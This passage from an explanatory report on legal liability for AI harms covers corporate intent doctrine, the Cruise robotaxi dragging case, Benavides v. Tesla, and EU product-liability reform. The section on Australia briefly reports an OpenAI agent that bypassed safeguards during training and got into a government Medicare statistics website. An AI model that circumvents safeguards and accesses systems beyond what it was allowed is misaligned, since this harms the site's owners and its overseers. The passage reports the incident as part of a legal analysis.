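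That becomes a problem when software makes the decision. Mihailis Diamantis, one of the critics of electronic persons, pointed out on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that an algorithm is not an employee and, in law, has no state of mind. Under respondeat superior, there is then no employee's conduct or state of mind to attribute to the company. If competing shops' pricing programs all settle on the same high price, for example, the result may look like a price-fixing agreement even though nobody agreed to anything. A court might find that a programmer was careless, but many of the most important corporate offences require purpose or knowledge. Diamantis feared that companies would respond by automating decisions before their software was ready.

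Diamantis proposes treating a company that gives an employee's job to an algorithm as if an employee had done what the algorithm did. *The Extended Corporate Mind*, his paper, borrows from a philosophical theory that a person's mind can include aids such as a calculator. A company's mind could likewise include its algorithms, without anyone having to decide whether the algorithms have minds of their own.

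This proposal could change the outcome of the delivery robot case. A human courier who thought a shape ahead was 62 per cent likely to be a person, and kept going, would be reckless. The company would therefore count as reckless too, even if every employee had been careful. But a program's score of 62 per cent may not mean what a courier would mean by it, so the comparison may not hold. To make such questions easier to answer, *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal measures of what a company knows when AI stores, retrieves and generates its information.

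### Australia's proposed offence

Australia is considering a way to avoid the question of intent. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that the model had bypassed safeguards during training. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government in mid-September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). OpenAI called the incident unintentional and will not face criminal penalties.

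Australia's federal criminal code is broader than English common law because a court can find a company at fault if its culture encouraged or tolerated an offence. But an employee, agent or officer must normally still commit the act itself. *Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026) quotes the lawyer Avinash Singh as saying that no Australian offence covers harm an AI system causes without human intent or negligence.

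On 10 November the Australian government accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct would commit the offence if the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

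Prosecutors would not need to find an employee with a guilty mind, but they would still need to know what the company had done to test and contain its model, so the offence makes traceability more important. In Dynamic Business's article *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, Michael Duffy of Monash University says it would be difficult to prove fault and to work out which harms were foreseeable. Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney expects civil penalties to be more useful and would keep criminal charges for reckless disregard of safety, as in workplace law.

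The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because the companies are too rich to fine effectively. Coffee has almost the opposite worry, that some companies own too little to fine effectively. A rich company can pay a very large fine, so the law usually sets the limit, and legislators can raise it.

Punishing the company also happens only after the harm is done. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that the consequences fall on the organisation and not on the component that chose the act. An AI agent has no job to lose, so it lacks the fear that may make an employee hesitate. DeBardeleben concludes that liability has to be turned into controls on the agent before it acts. For example, the process that proposes an action should not also be the only one that approves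 and audits it.

### The Cruise crash

The Cruise case is the best test so far of what punishing a company for an AI system's behaviour can achieve. Cruise was a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against a red light. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She was seriously injured.

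Cruise published the conclusions of Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired to find the cause. The car had identified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan. But it misclassified its own frontal collision with her as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. It also failed to detect that someone was underneath it.

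As in Tempe, a misclassification did so much damage because of what the software was built to do next. Outsiders can't trace that design decision much further. Bryant Walker Smith complained in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Cruise had blacked out large parts of Exponent's analysis, including how many exterior views the car's cameras could capture.

Cruise also hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine how it had dealt with regulators and the press. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, describes what employees knew and when. Cruise's 12.53 am press statement did not mention the dragging because the people who wrote it did not yet know. At 3.45 am an engineering director posted the news in a company chat channel. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time Cruise began briefing officials later that day.

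In their first briefings to the city's mayor's office, NHTSA and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Cruise's representatives did not mention the dragging. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed it, and assumed that officials would ask questions. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. What people learned from Cruise depended on who they were:

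| Audience | What Cruise told or showed them |
|---|---|
| Journalists | A video that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman, and no correction later |
| NHTSA | On 3 October, a call in which the dragging did not play, then a copy of the full video; two written reports that left it out; a full account on 3 November |
| California DMV | No spoken mention on 3 October; the DMV says it did not see the dragging and learned of it from another agency |
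| Public Utilities Commission | An offer to show the full video, which Cruise employees say the commission declined |
| San Francisco police, fire and transport officials | The full video and a discussion of the dragging, according to Cruise employees |

Cruise twice left out the dragging, even though NHTSA's form specifically asked for "post-crash details". But this pattern does not look like a simple plan to hide it, because Cruise gave NHTSA the video within hours. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise's leaders had been preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car, rather than the Nissan, for the first impact.

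The firm, whose clients were Cruise and GM, concluded in January 2024 that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but it had not interviewed any regulators or finished its work. Smith noted that the firm's report contains almost nothing about GM's role, although Cruise described the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA only at GM's urging. He also thinks Cruise clearly misled the public and, at some point, did so intentionally.

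That November, Cruise admitted to a federal crime, accepting responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. This does not quite contradict the earlier finding, because someone can try to influence an investigation by leaving out an awkward fact without expecting to hide it permanently. A company may also accept a charge to avoid a trial. Still, the admission is a good reason not to treat the findings of a company's own lawyers as final.

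### Punished for the design or for hiding the facts

| Date | Consequence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | Danger to the public, and failure to disclose the dragging |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls all 950 of its cars for a software update | The car's behaviour after a collision |
| By January 2024 | Chief executive and other leaders leave, including nine people in December | Mostly the company's response to the crash |
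| September 2024 | $1.5 million civil penalty from NHTSA | Incomplete reports |
| November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine | A false record |
| December 2024 | GM stops funding Cruise's robotaxis | The cost of expanding, and growing competition, according to GM |

Both fines were for hiding the facts. NHTSA's *Consent Order* settles only the penalties for Cruise's crash reports and expressly leaves open a separate investigation into its driving system. The agency does not explain how it reached $1.5 million. At the current maximum of $27,874 a day, the penalties for two reports left incomplete for 31 and 23 days would total almost exactly that amount. A daily penalty increases with the time a company withholds information, regardless of how badly its car hurt someone.

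The ordinary rules for attributing knowledge to a company help explain this. People wrote the false report, and colleagues had told them or could have told them about the dragging, but nobody at Cruise had meant a car to drag anyone. Diamantis's proposal might not have changed much, because a human driver who honestly mistook the type of collision and pulled over would probably have been careless at most. To punish Cruise for the design, prosecutors would have needed an offence based on failing to take reasonable care, like the one Australia is considering.

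A good argument for punishing concealment more readily than design errors is that a company that loses little by lying can make any harm untraceable. But the company may then write complete reports without making its cars safer. NHTSA tried to avoid this by using Cruise's reporting failure to gain oversight of its design. It required Cruise to report every 90 days on its software updates, its cars' traffic violations and the safety measures it used to decide whether to expand.

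The fines can't explain Cruise's first changes, because they came later. By January 2024 Cruise had stopped its driverless cars nationwide, changed the software, replaced much of its leadership and created the post of chief safety officer. Newsday links the nationwide halt to the California regulators' finding that the cars were a danger to the public. Fear of fines may have helped, but the fines totaled only $2 million, about what GM took in every six minutes in 2023. The regulators' suspension stopped Cruise from carrying paying passengers in its most important market, and so in effect imprisoned the company, which Coffee thought was impossible.

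The suspension cannot be separated from the publicity and the pressure from GM, because all three came within weeks. Coffee had considered publicity as a punishment, but at Cruise the fear of bad headlines helped lead the company to leave out the dragging. The harm also spread as he had feared. Cruise dismissed nearly a quarter of its employees, most of whom must have had nothing to do with the briefings.

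The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it if the company keeps its promises. Cruise had to cooperate for three years, run a safety compliance programme and report on it annually. Coffee (2022) argues in *Crime and the Corporation* that corporate criminal liability "largely fails" to deter, and blames such agreements and the generous credit given to compliance programmes that have already failed. The agreement did help prosecutors, because Cruise shared privileged documents and made witnesses available.

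A month after the agreement, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi service and move Cruise's technical staff to driver assistance, so the agreement had little time to reform the service. GM's decision removed any danger from Cruise's robotaxis, but it is weak evidence that punishment makes a developer build safer ones. GM gave commercial reasons, though losing the permits and more than a year of business in San Francisco must have made the service harder to justify.

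## Product liability for a defective design

Cruise was fined twice, but not for designing a car that pulled over with a woman underneath it. Someone who sues under product liability law can challenge the design directly. The plaintiff has to show that the product was defective, but not that anyone lied, meant harm or was careless.

### Three kinds of defect

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. Most states recognise warning defects as well as design defects and manufacturing defects, which are faults in single units. A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a danger they might not know of, such as a robot's poor vision at dusk.

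If a robot left the factory with a cracked camera lens, the claimant only has to compare it with its blueprint to show that it was defective, and the maker can't defend itself by showing how careful the factory was. To show that the design itself was defective, she needs some other standard of how safe the robot should have been.

Lawyers for crash victims have therefore tried to treat errors in AI as manufacturing defects, as they did in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about Tesla's Autopilot. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida rejected the argument in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) because nothing suggested that this car's software differed from what Tesla had intended.

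The self-adjusting delivery robot would be a harder case. Its threshold of 70 per cent may differ from every other robot's, but it reached that figure by learning, as its makers designed it to do. If a court called the threshold a manufacturing defect, the injured woman would not have to show that the design was defective.

### Two tests for a design

Florida courts use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in another foreseeable way. Most people expect a delivery robot to stop for pedestrians, so the woman with the broken hip would have a good case. The test is harder to apply to machines so new that people have no settled idea how safe they should be.

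Under the risk-utility test, the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without it. In economic terms, an alternative is worth adopting if

*C* < (*N*₀ − *N*₁) × *L*

where *C* is its extra cost per year, *N*₀ and *N*₁ are the injuries expected per year under the old and new designs, and *L* is the average loss per injury. The cost includes anything the product now does worse.

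Suppose the fleet of 5,000 robots injures five people a year. A lower threshold in poor light would prevent four of these injuries, but the extra needless stops would cost $100,000 a year. Heat-sensing cameras would prevent all five injuries and cost $300 per robot per year.

| Design | Extra cost per year | Injuries per year | Cost plus harm, at $40,000 per injury | Cost plus harm, at $400,000 per injury |
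|---|---|---|---|---|
| As sold | $0 | 5 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Lower threshold in poor light | $100,000 | 1 | $140,000 | $500,000 |
| Heat-sensing cameras | $1,500,000 | 0 | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |

At $40,000 per injury, the lower threshold prevents $160,000 of harm for $100,000, so the robot is defective without it. The cameras cost far more than the $200,000 of harm they prevent. But $40,000 covers only the woman's medical bills and lost wages. If pain and a permanent limp bring the loss to $400,000, the cameras are also worth adding to the robot as sold. They are still not worth choosing over the lower threshold, because they would prevent only one more injury for an extra $1.4 million.

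Jurors rarely see figures this tidy. They usually hear experts disagree about what an alternative would have cost and whether it would have worked.

The manager's state of mind is not part of the calculation. The robot would still be defective even if the manager had followed every procedure. The two reports of near misses at dusk might help show that the risk was foreseeable, but the court would not need to decide whether the manager was to blame for ignoring them.

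Critics object that the risk-utility test is negligence under another name, since a careful engineer would make the same comparison. The two overlap heavily, but a company accused of selling a defective design has to defend the design itself, while in a negligence case it can defend how its staff behaved.

### The claimant has to identify the flaw

The woman would usually need an expert to identify the design flaw, and evidence that the flaw was a substantial cause of her injury. Under the risk-utility test, she would also need to show a feasible alternative design. Showing only that the robot hit her is not enough, since Florida law does not make manufacturers insure everyone against accidents involving their products, or require them to choose the safest possible design.

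Some claims fail before trial because of this requirement. In New York, a woman said a malfunctioning touchscreen made her lose control of her 2021 Tesla, but her only evidence was her own testimony. A federal judge ruled for Tesla because claims about complex software require expert evidence, according to Insurance Journal's *Driver Fails to Back Up Claim That Tesla Touchscreen Defect Caused Accident* (2026). In its *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington also ruled for Tesla without a trial, against a family who alleged design defects after their Model X crashed.

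Florida makes an exception when a product malfunctions during normal use, because jurors may then infer that it was defective. Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded. This presumption is most useful when a product does something that no product of its kind should do. It is less useful when the claimant objects to something the designers intended their software to do.

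A design claim therefore requires much of the same tracing as a crash investigation, but nobody has to find out which engineer or manager made the decision.

### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S. He was using Autopilot on a mostly unlit two-lane road. The system would have kept the car to 45 mph, but he pressed the accelerator and took it to 62. He was on a call with an airline when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

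The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into two people. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither braked nor sounded an alarm. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 150 feet (46 metres) away. The car displayed a visual alert, but the driver was looking at the floor.

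McGee admitted he had not been watching the road and that stopping at signs was his job. But he also testified, "I trusted the technology too much" (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). He had believed the car would warn him and brake if it detected something ahead.

Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla. Their experts criticised several parts of the design and suggested alternatives:

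| Alleged flaw | Suggested alternative | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot worked on roads for which Tesla had not designed it | Block it on those roads, as General Motors already did with its Super Cruise system | Under industry guidance, the driver decides when to use driver assistance |
| It did too little to keep drivers attentive | Disable automatic steering for a week after three lockouts for inattention | A carmaker does not have to make a car that tolerates every driver error |
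| It did not warn or brake for obstacles it had detected | Warn or brake as soon as it detects them | The system was meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and no other car of the time would have stopped |

Autopilot locked out drivers who kept ignoring its warnings, but they could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had been locked out 23 times in the three months he had owned the car, including once on that trip. The proposed week's suspension would have needed no new hardware, though customers would have lost the use of a feature they had paid for.

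The claim about automatic braking was weaker. One expert could not say whether the emergency braking had failed or Autopilot had suppressed it, and the other never concluded that the braking should have activated.

The experts also conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Judge Bloom replied that an injury can have several causes, and that a jury could reasonably find that Autopilot's design was a substantial one. There was evidence that the design made drivers complacent, so McGee's inattention did not necessarily rule out the design as a cause of the crash.

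### What Tesla had led drivers to expect

Tesla's manual warned drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, and to pay full attention. McGee had not read it, which would normally defeat a claim about inadequate warnings. Bloom let the claim go to trial because an expert testified that the manual, which drivers read on the car's touchscreen, was hard to access.

Tesla's publicity gave a different impression from its manual. In one video, Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that radar gave the car "superhuman sensors". Two days before the crash, he predicted that, by the following year at the latest, human intervention would make driving less safe.

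There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard these statements, and he did not think Musk had influenced his decision to buy the car. Bloom dismissed a separate claim of negligent misrepresentation because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla told them. But the victims' lawyers could still argue that Tesla had led ordinary drivers to expect Autopilot to protect them from their own carelessness.

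A survey Tesla commissioned in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 per cent, thought the car could drive itself. In a large fleet, 7 per cent is a lot of drivers, even if, as Tesla could point out, the great majority understood the system. A bystander cannot tell whether an approaching driver is one who misunderstood it.

### The dispute over the crash data

Tesla held much of the evidence. Electrek (2025), in an account hostile to the company, reports that the car uploaded video and other data to Tesla's servers within about three minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. The police and the victims' lawyers spent years trying to get this data.

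When the lawyers asked for video from the crash, Tesla replied that it did not have access to the car's computers, which it believed the Florida Highway Patrol was holding. In March 2024 a magistrate judge ordered Tesla to hand over any such video and any further call logs that existed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. Tesla later said it had made a mistake in not providing the evidence earlier and had not withheld it deliberately, Condon reported.

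Whatever the reason for the delay, the data mattered. One of the victims' experts relied on the car's video to show that it had detected the stop sign and the Tahoe. Without the video, Tesla could more easily have argued that the car had no chance to warn McGee. A federal crash investigator can subpoena data, and a private claimant can ask a court to order its release. But someone who does not know a recording exists may not ask for it.

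### A third of the fault and $243 million

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, as Marquette Law School reported. The jury assessed the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla owes only its share of that, about $43 million, made up of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Insurance Journal. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial.

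McGee's share of the compensation is about $86 million. He had settled separately for an undisclosed sum, and Tesla does not have to make up any shortfall.

The jury could find both that the driver was careless and that the car was defective. In Tempe and in the fatal Tesla crash near Los Angeles, prosecutors charged only the human. Awad and colleagues had worried that juries would put too little pressure on carmakers when the car and the driver both fail. This jury considered the driver mainly responsible, but it also assigned some responsibility to the carmaker despite the driver's admission.

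### The arguments on appeal

Tesla asked for a judgment in its favour, a new trial or a smaller award. Bloom refused on 20 February 2026. She held that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments for setting it aside.

Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending. If the judges find that the car was not defective, Tesla will owe nothing. If they overturn only the punitive damages, it will still owe the $43 million.

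*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the jury held Tesla's design to an unreasonable standard. In 2019, few cars blocked driver assistance by location, used cameras to monitor drivers or braked for hazards outside their lane, so ordinary buyers would not have expected these features. Florida law also requires courts to judge a product by the technical knowledge of its time. Braking for more kinds of hazard could also cause needless stops and rear-end collisions.

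This is a good argument about braking. Uber restricted its test cars' braking because of a similar worry. The argument is less convincing about blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads, which would not cause needless braking. The victims' experts testified that General Motors was already doing this, and even an uncommon feature can be within the technical knowledge of its time. Tesla's better argument on this point is that McGee might have crashed anyway.

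The Chamber also warns that the verdict will discourage innovation. A carmaker that offers no driver assistance cannot be liable for failing to restrict it, so some companies might leave out features that save lives. But the victims did not need to show that Tesla should have sold the car without Autopilot. The restriction they proposed would still have let drivers use Autopilot on the highways Tesla had designed it for.

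The punitive damages are more vulnerable. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, points out that strict liability requires no fault, but Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or for gross negligence comparable to criminal manslaughter. It argues that Tesla followed industry standards, tried to reduce misuse and bore less of the fault than McGee. It also cites *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on facts the group considers similar.

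Before the trial, the victims argued that Tesla had known since a fatal crash in 2016 that drivers misused Autopilot. They accused it of putting off a fix until 2023 to collect more data from its cars and increase its profits. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said the case was an indictment of Tesla's "reckless and unsafe deployment of its system", not of autonomous vehicles, according to CBT News.

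The compensation can therefore stand even if nobody at Tesla was culpable, but the punitive award requires a finding that the company was seriously at fault. The jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability, according to the Washington Legal Foundation, so the appeal judges must decide whether the evidence was strong enough to support that award.

They may also have to decide whether the punitive damages are too high. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. The $200 million award is within the cap if the court counts the victims' whole loss of $129 million, but not if it counts only Tesla's share. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to count only Tesla's share if it does not reverse the verdict or remove the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot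 crash verdict*. Tesla (2025) argued in its motion to Bloom that the US Constitution caps the punitive damages at Tesla's share of the compensation.

| Outcome, if the finding of a defect and the compensation stand | Punitive damages | Total Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Award upheld in full | $200 million | $243 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $128 million | $170 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $43 million | $85 million |
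| No punitive damages | $0 | $43 million |

A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

### Cases that Tesla won or settled

Other juries have sided with Tesla. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected the claims of Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a kerb on a city street while Autopilot was engaged. Later that year Tesla won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. Marquette Law School notes that the driver had been drinking.

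*Benavides* was different because the victims were bystanders who had not bought the car, ignored its warnings or chosen to trust it. Jurors may find it easier to hold a carmaker responsible when the driver they blame isn't the person seeking compensation. One verdict can't show how much this mattered, since the evidence about the design also differed.

Many other cases settle. Tesla settled with the family of a driver named Huang, who died when his car hit a concrete barrier while he was playing a game on his phone. In September 2026 it settled another case shortly before a jury would have heard it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The case arose from a 2023 crash in California, in which Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez's Model S hit a fire engine at about 70 mph with Autopilot on. The crash killed him and seriously injured his brother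 Caleb.

The judge in the Mendoza case had ruled that the name "Autopilot" was itself misleading and allowed claims of fraudulent misrepresentation to continue. 凤凰网 attributes the settlement to that ruling, which is plausible, but the terms are confidential. It also reports that in June 2026 Tesla settled a case about a pedestrian's death that involved Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver assistance system.

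A settlement may pay victims sooner and spare them the risk of losing at trial. But it produces no finding about whether the design was defective, and evidence that a trial would have made public may stay private. The next family to sue may have to pay an expert to find the same flaw.

### Whether software is a product

Nobody in *Benavides* doubted that a car is a product. It is less clear whether a chatbot is a product. If it is not, a person harmed by it usually has to prove negligence.

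American courts have traditionally treated products as physical things that companies sell, as opposed to services or ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones were safe to eat. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. It also suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product.

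Not all courts have taken up the suggestion. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court considered an algorithm that New Jersey judges used in deciding whether to release defendants before trial. A man whom a court had released allegedly murdered Christian Rodgers, and Rodgers's mother sued. The court held that the algorithm was not a product under New Jersey law because nobody distributed it commercially and it was neither a physical object nor similar to one.

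By contrast, Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, let product liability claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case about the 14-year-old who died by suicide after using a chatbot. In May 2025 she allowed claims about the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but excluded claims about the ideas or expressions within it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

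Conway's distinction makes sense for an age check, which works the same way whatever the chatbot writes. It is harder to apply to the chatbot's words. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to stop taking essential medicine. The user's family could describe the problem as a harmful idea, or as the developer's failure to train the model to refuse. Courts that accept the second description will still need evidence that a safer model was feasible and would not have refused too many harmless questions.

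### The AI LEAD Act

A bill in the US Senate, the AI LEAD Act, would define AI systems as products by statute, as the European Union has done for software. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though senators could reintroduce it.

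The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. State attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue too. Developers could not use their terms of service to escape this liability. A deployer could also be liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. In the delivery robot case, the woman could already claim that the robot was a defective product, so the bill would make more difference to people harmed by chatbots and other software with no physical form.

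Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, is sceptical of laws written for particular technologies. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he argues that general liability principles can already deal with AI, and that premature legislation tends to lock in early designs and favour large companies that can influence the rules. *Benavides* gives his argument some support, because the court applied Florida's ordinary defect tests to Autopilot without needing a special law.

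His argument is weaker where courts disagree about whether those tests apply. Judges can resolve the disagreement only if cases reach them, and *Garcia* settled before an appeals court could rule. A statute that classified AI systems as products would remove that uncertainty without prescribing how to build them. But claimants would still have to prove that the system was defective, which is hard when the developer has most of the evidence and nobody can fully explain why the model behaved as it did.

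## Liability that needs neither a culprit nor a full trace

Legislators and courts have four ways to help an injured person who cannot prove that an AI system's design was defective. They can shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer, make an insurer pay first, judge the machine as they would a human driver, or make someone pay regardless of the cause.

An invented case shows how these differ. One evening in 2028, a driverless taxi on a lit street turns across a cycle lane and hits a cyclist who has right of way. A shop's camera records the turn. The impact wrecks the car's data storage before the car can upload a copy, so nobody can tell whether the car failed to see her, misjudged her speed or had a faulty sensor. A developer built the car and sold it to a taxi company. The cyclist's losses come to $60,000: $30,000 in medical bills, $20,000 in lost wages and $10,000 for pain. She had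 no light on, and a court that takes this into account would reduce her compensation by 20 per cent.

| Device | Who pays | What the victim must prove | What the payer can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted burden of proof (EU) | Manufacturer | Damage, plus enough to raise a presumption of defect and causation | Contributions from other liable companies |
| Insurer pays first (UK) | The car's insurer | That the car caused the accident while driving itself | Whatever someone else would have owed the victim |
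| Computer-driver standard (US proposal) | Manufacturer | That the car drove worse than a careful human would have | Contributions from suppliers, by contract or by proving a defect |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Whoever carries on the activity | That the activity caused the harm | Contributions from anyone else at fault |
| No-fault fund | The fund | An injury of a kind the fund covers | Usually only levies on the industry |

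### Moving the burden of proof

The European Union's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2024), eases the burden of proof. It counts software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

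In judging this, courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence fails if the defect comes from software or a missing safety update that the manufacturer still controls. The developer of the self-adjusting delivery robot therefore could not escape liability by showing that the threshold was 50 per cent when the robot left the factory.

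The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but she gets help. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
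- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court presumes causation too. Sometimes proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because the technology is complex. If the claimant then shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, the court must presume them. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

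The cyclist probably can't argue that the developer failed to disclose evidence, because the developer can't read the log either. She can argue that turning into a visible cyclist is an obvious malfunction, though the developer might reply that human drivers do the same. If her argument fails, she can use the shop's video to show that a defect is likely and ask the court to presume one. The developer would then have to rebut the presumption without being able to read its own log. In Florida, by contrast, she would usually need an expert to identify the flaw.

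If she wins, she should collect about $48,000. The court can reduce the award for her own carelessness, but not because a third party also contributed to the accident. The developer can try to recover money from a sensor supplier whose component was defective, although the missing log makes the defect hard to prove. If the developer is based outside the EU, she can also claim from the importer.

The directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost private data. It is much less useful for other kinds of harm. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that someone whose AI agent loses their money has no claim under it.

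### Which countries have changed their law

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. By early December, at least four of the 27 had passed the necessary legislation. Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so by the summer, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) and to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* by Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025, updated August 2026).

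Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, passed the law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria had only a ministry's draft as of 4 December. In the summer, Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

A late start matters because a directive does not by itself give people rights against private companies. Until Austria passes its law, a cyclist there would have to rely on the old rules, which judges would interpret in line with the directive as far as they could. She might also be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

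The directive covers only products that companies first sell or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, which would have left products launched that day covered by neither the old law nor the new one, and the EU corrected it in May. A taxi that entered service in November 2026 stays under the old directive, which did not mention software.

National laws will also differ somewhat. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to trigger. The directive does not clearly allow this, so courts may have to decide whether the less demanding wording is lawful.

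### The proposal the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for lawsuits that allege fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a proven fault had led to the AI's harmful output. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

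In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger. If one exploded in someone's house, she said, everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook.

Kokalari's answer is incomplete because the AI Act lets regulators fine companies but does not compensate victims. Van Sparrentak's comparison is also less apt than it sounds, since the new product liability rules already cover injuries from commercial software much as they cover injuries from a charger. The larger gap is in protection against harm to businesses and harm during testing. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, says that neither the public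 nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments go wrong.

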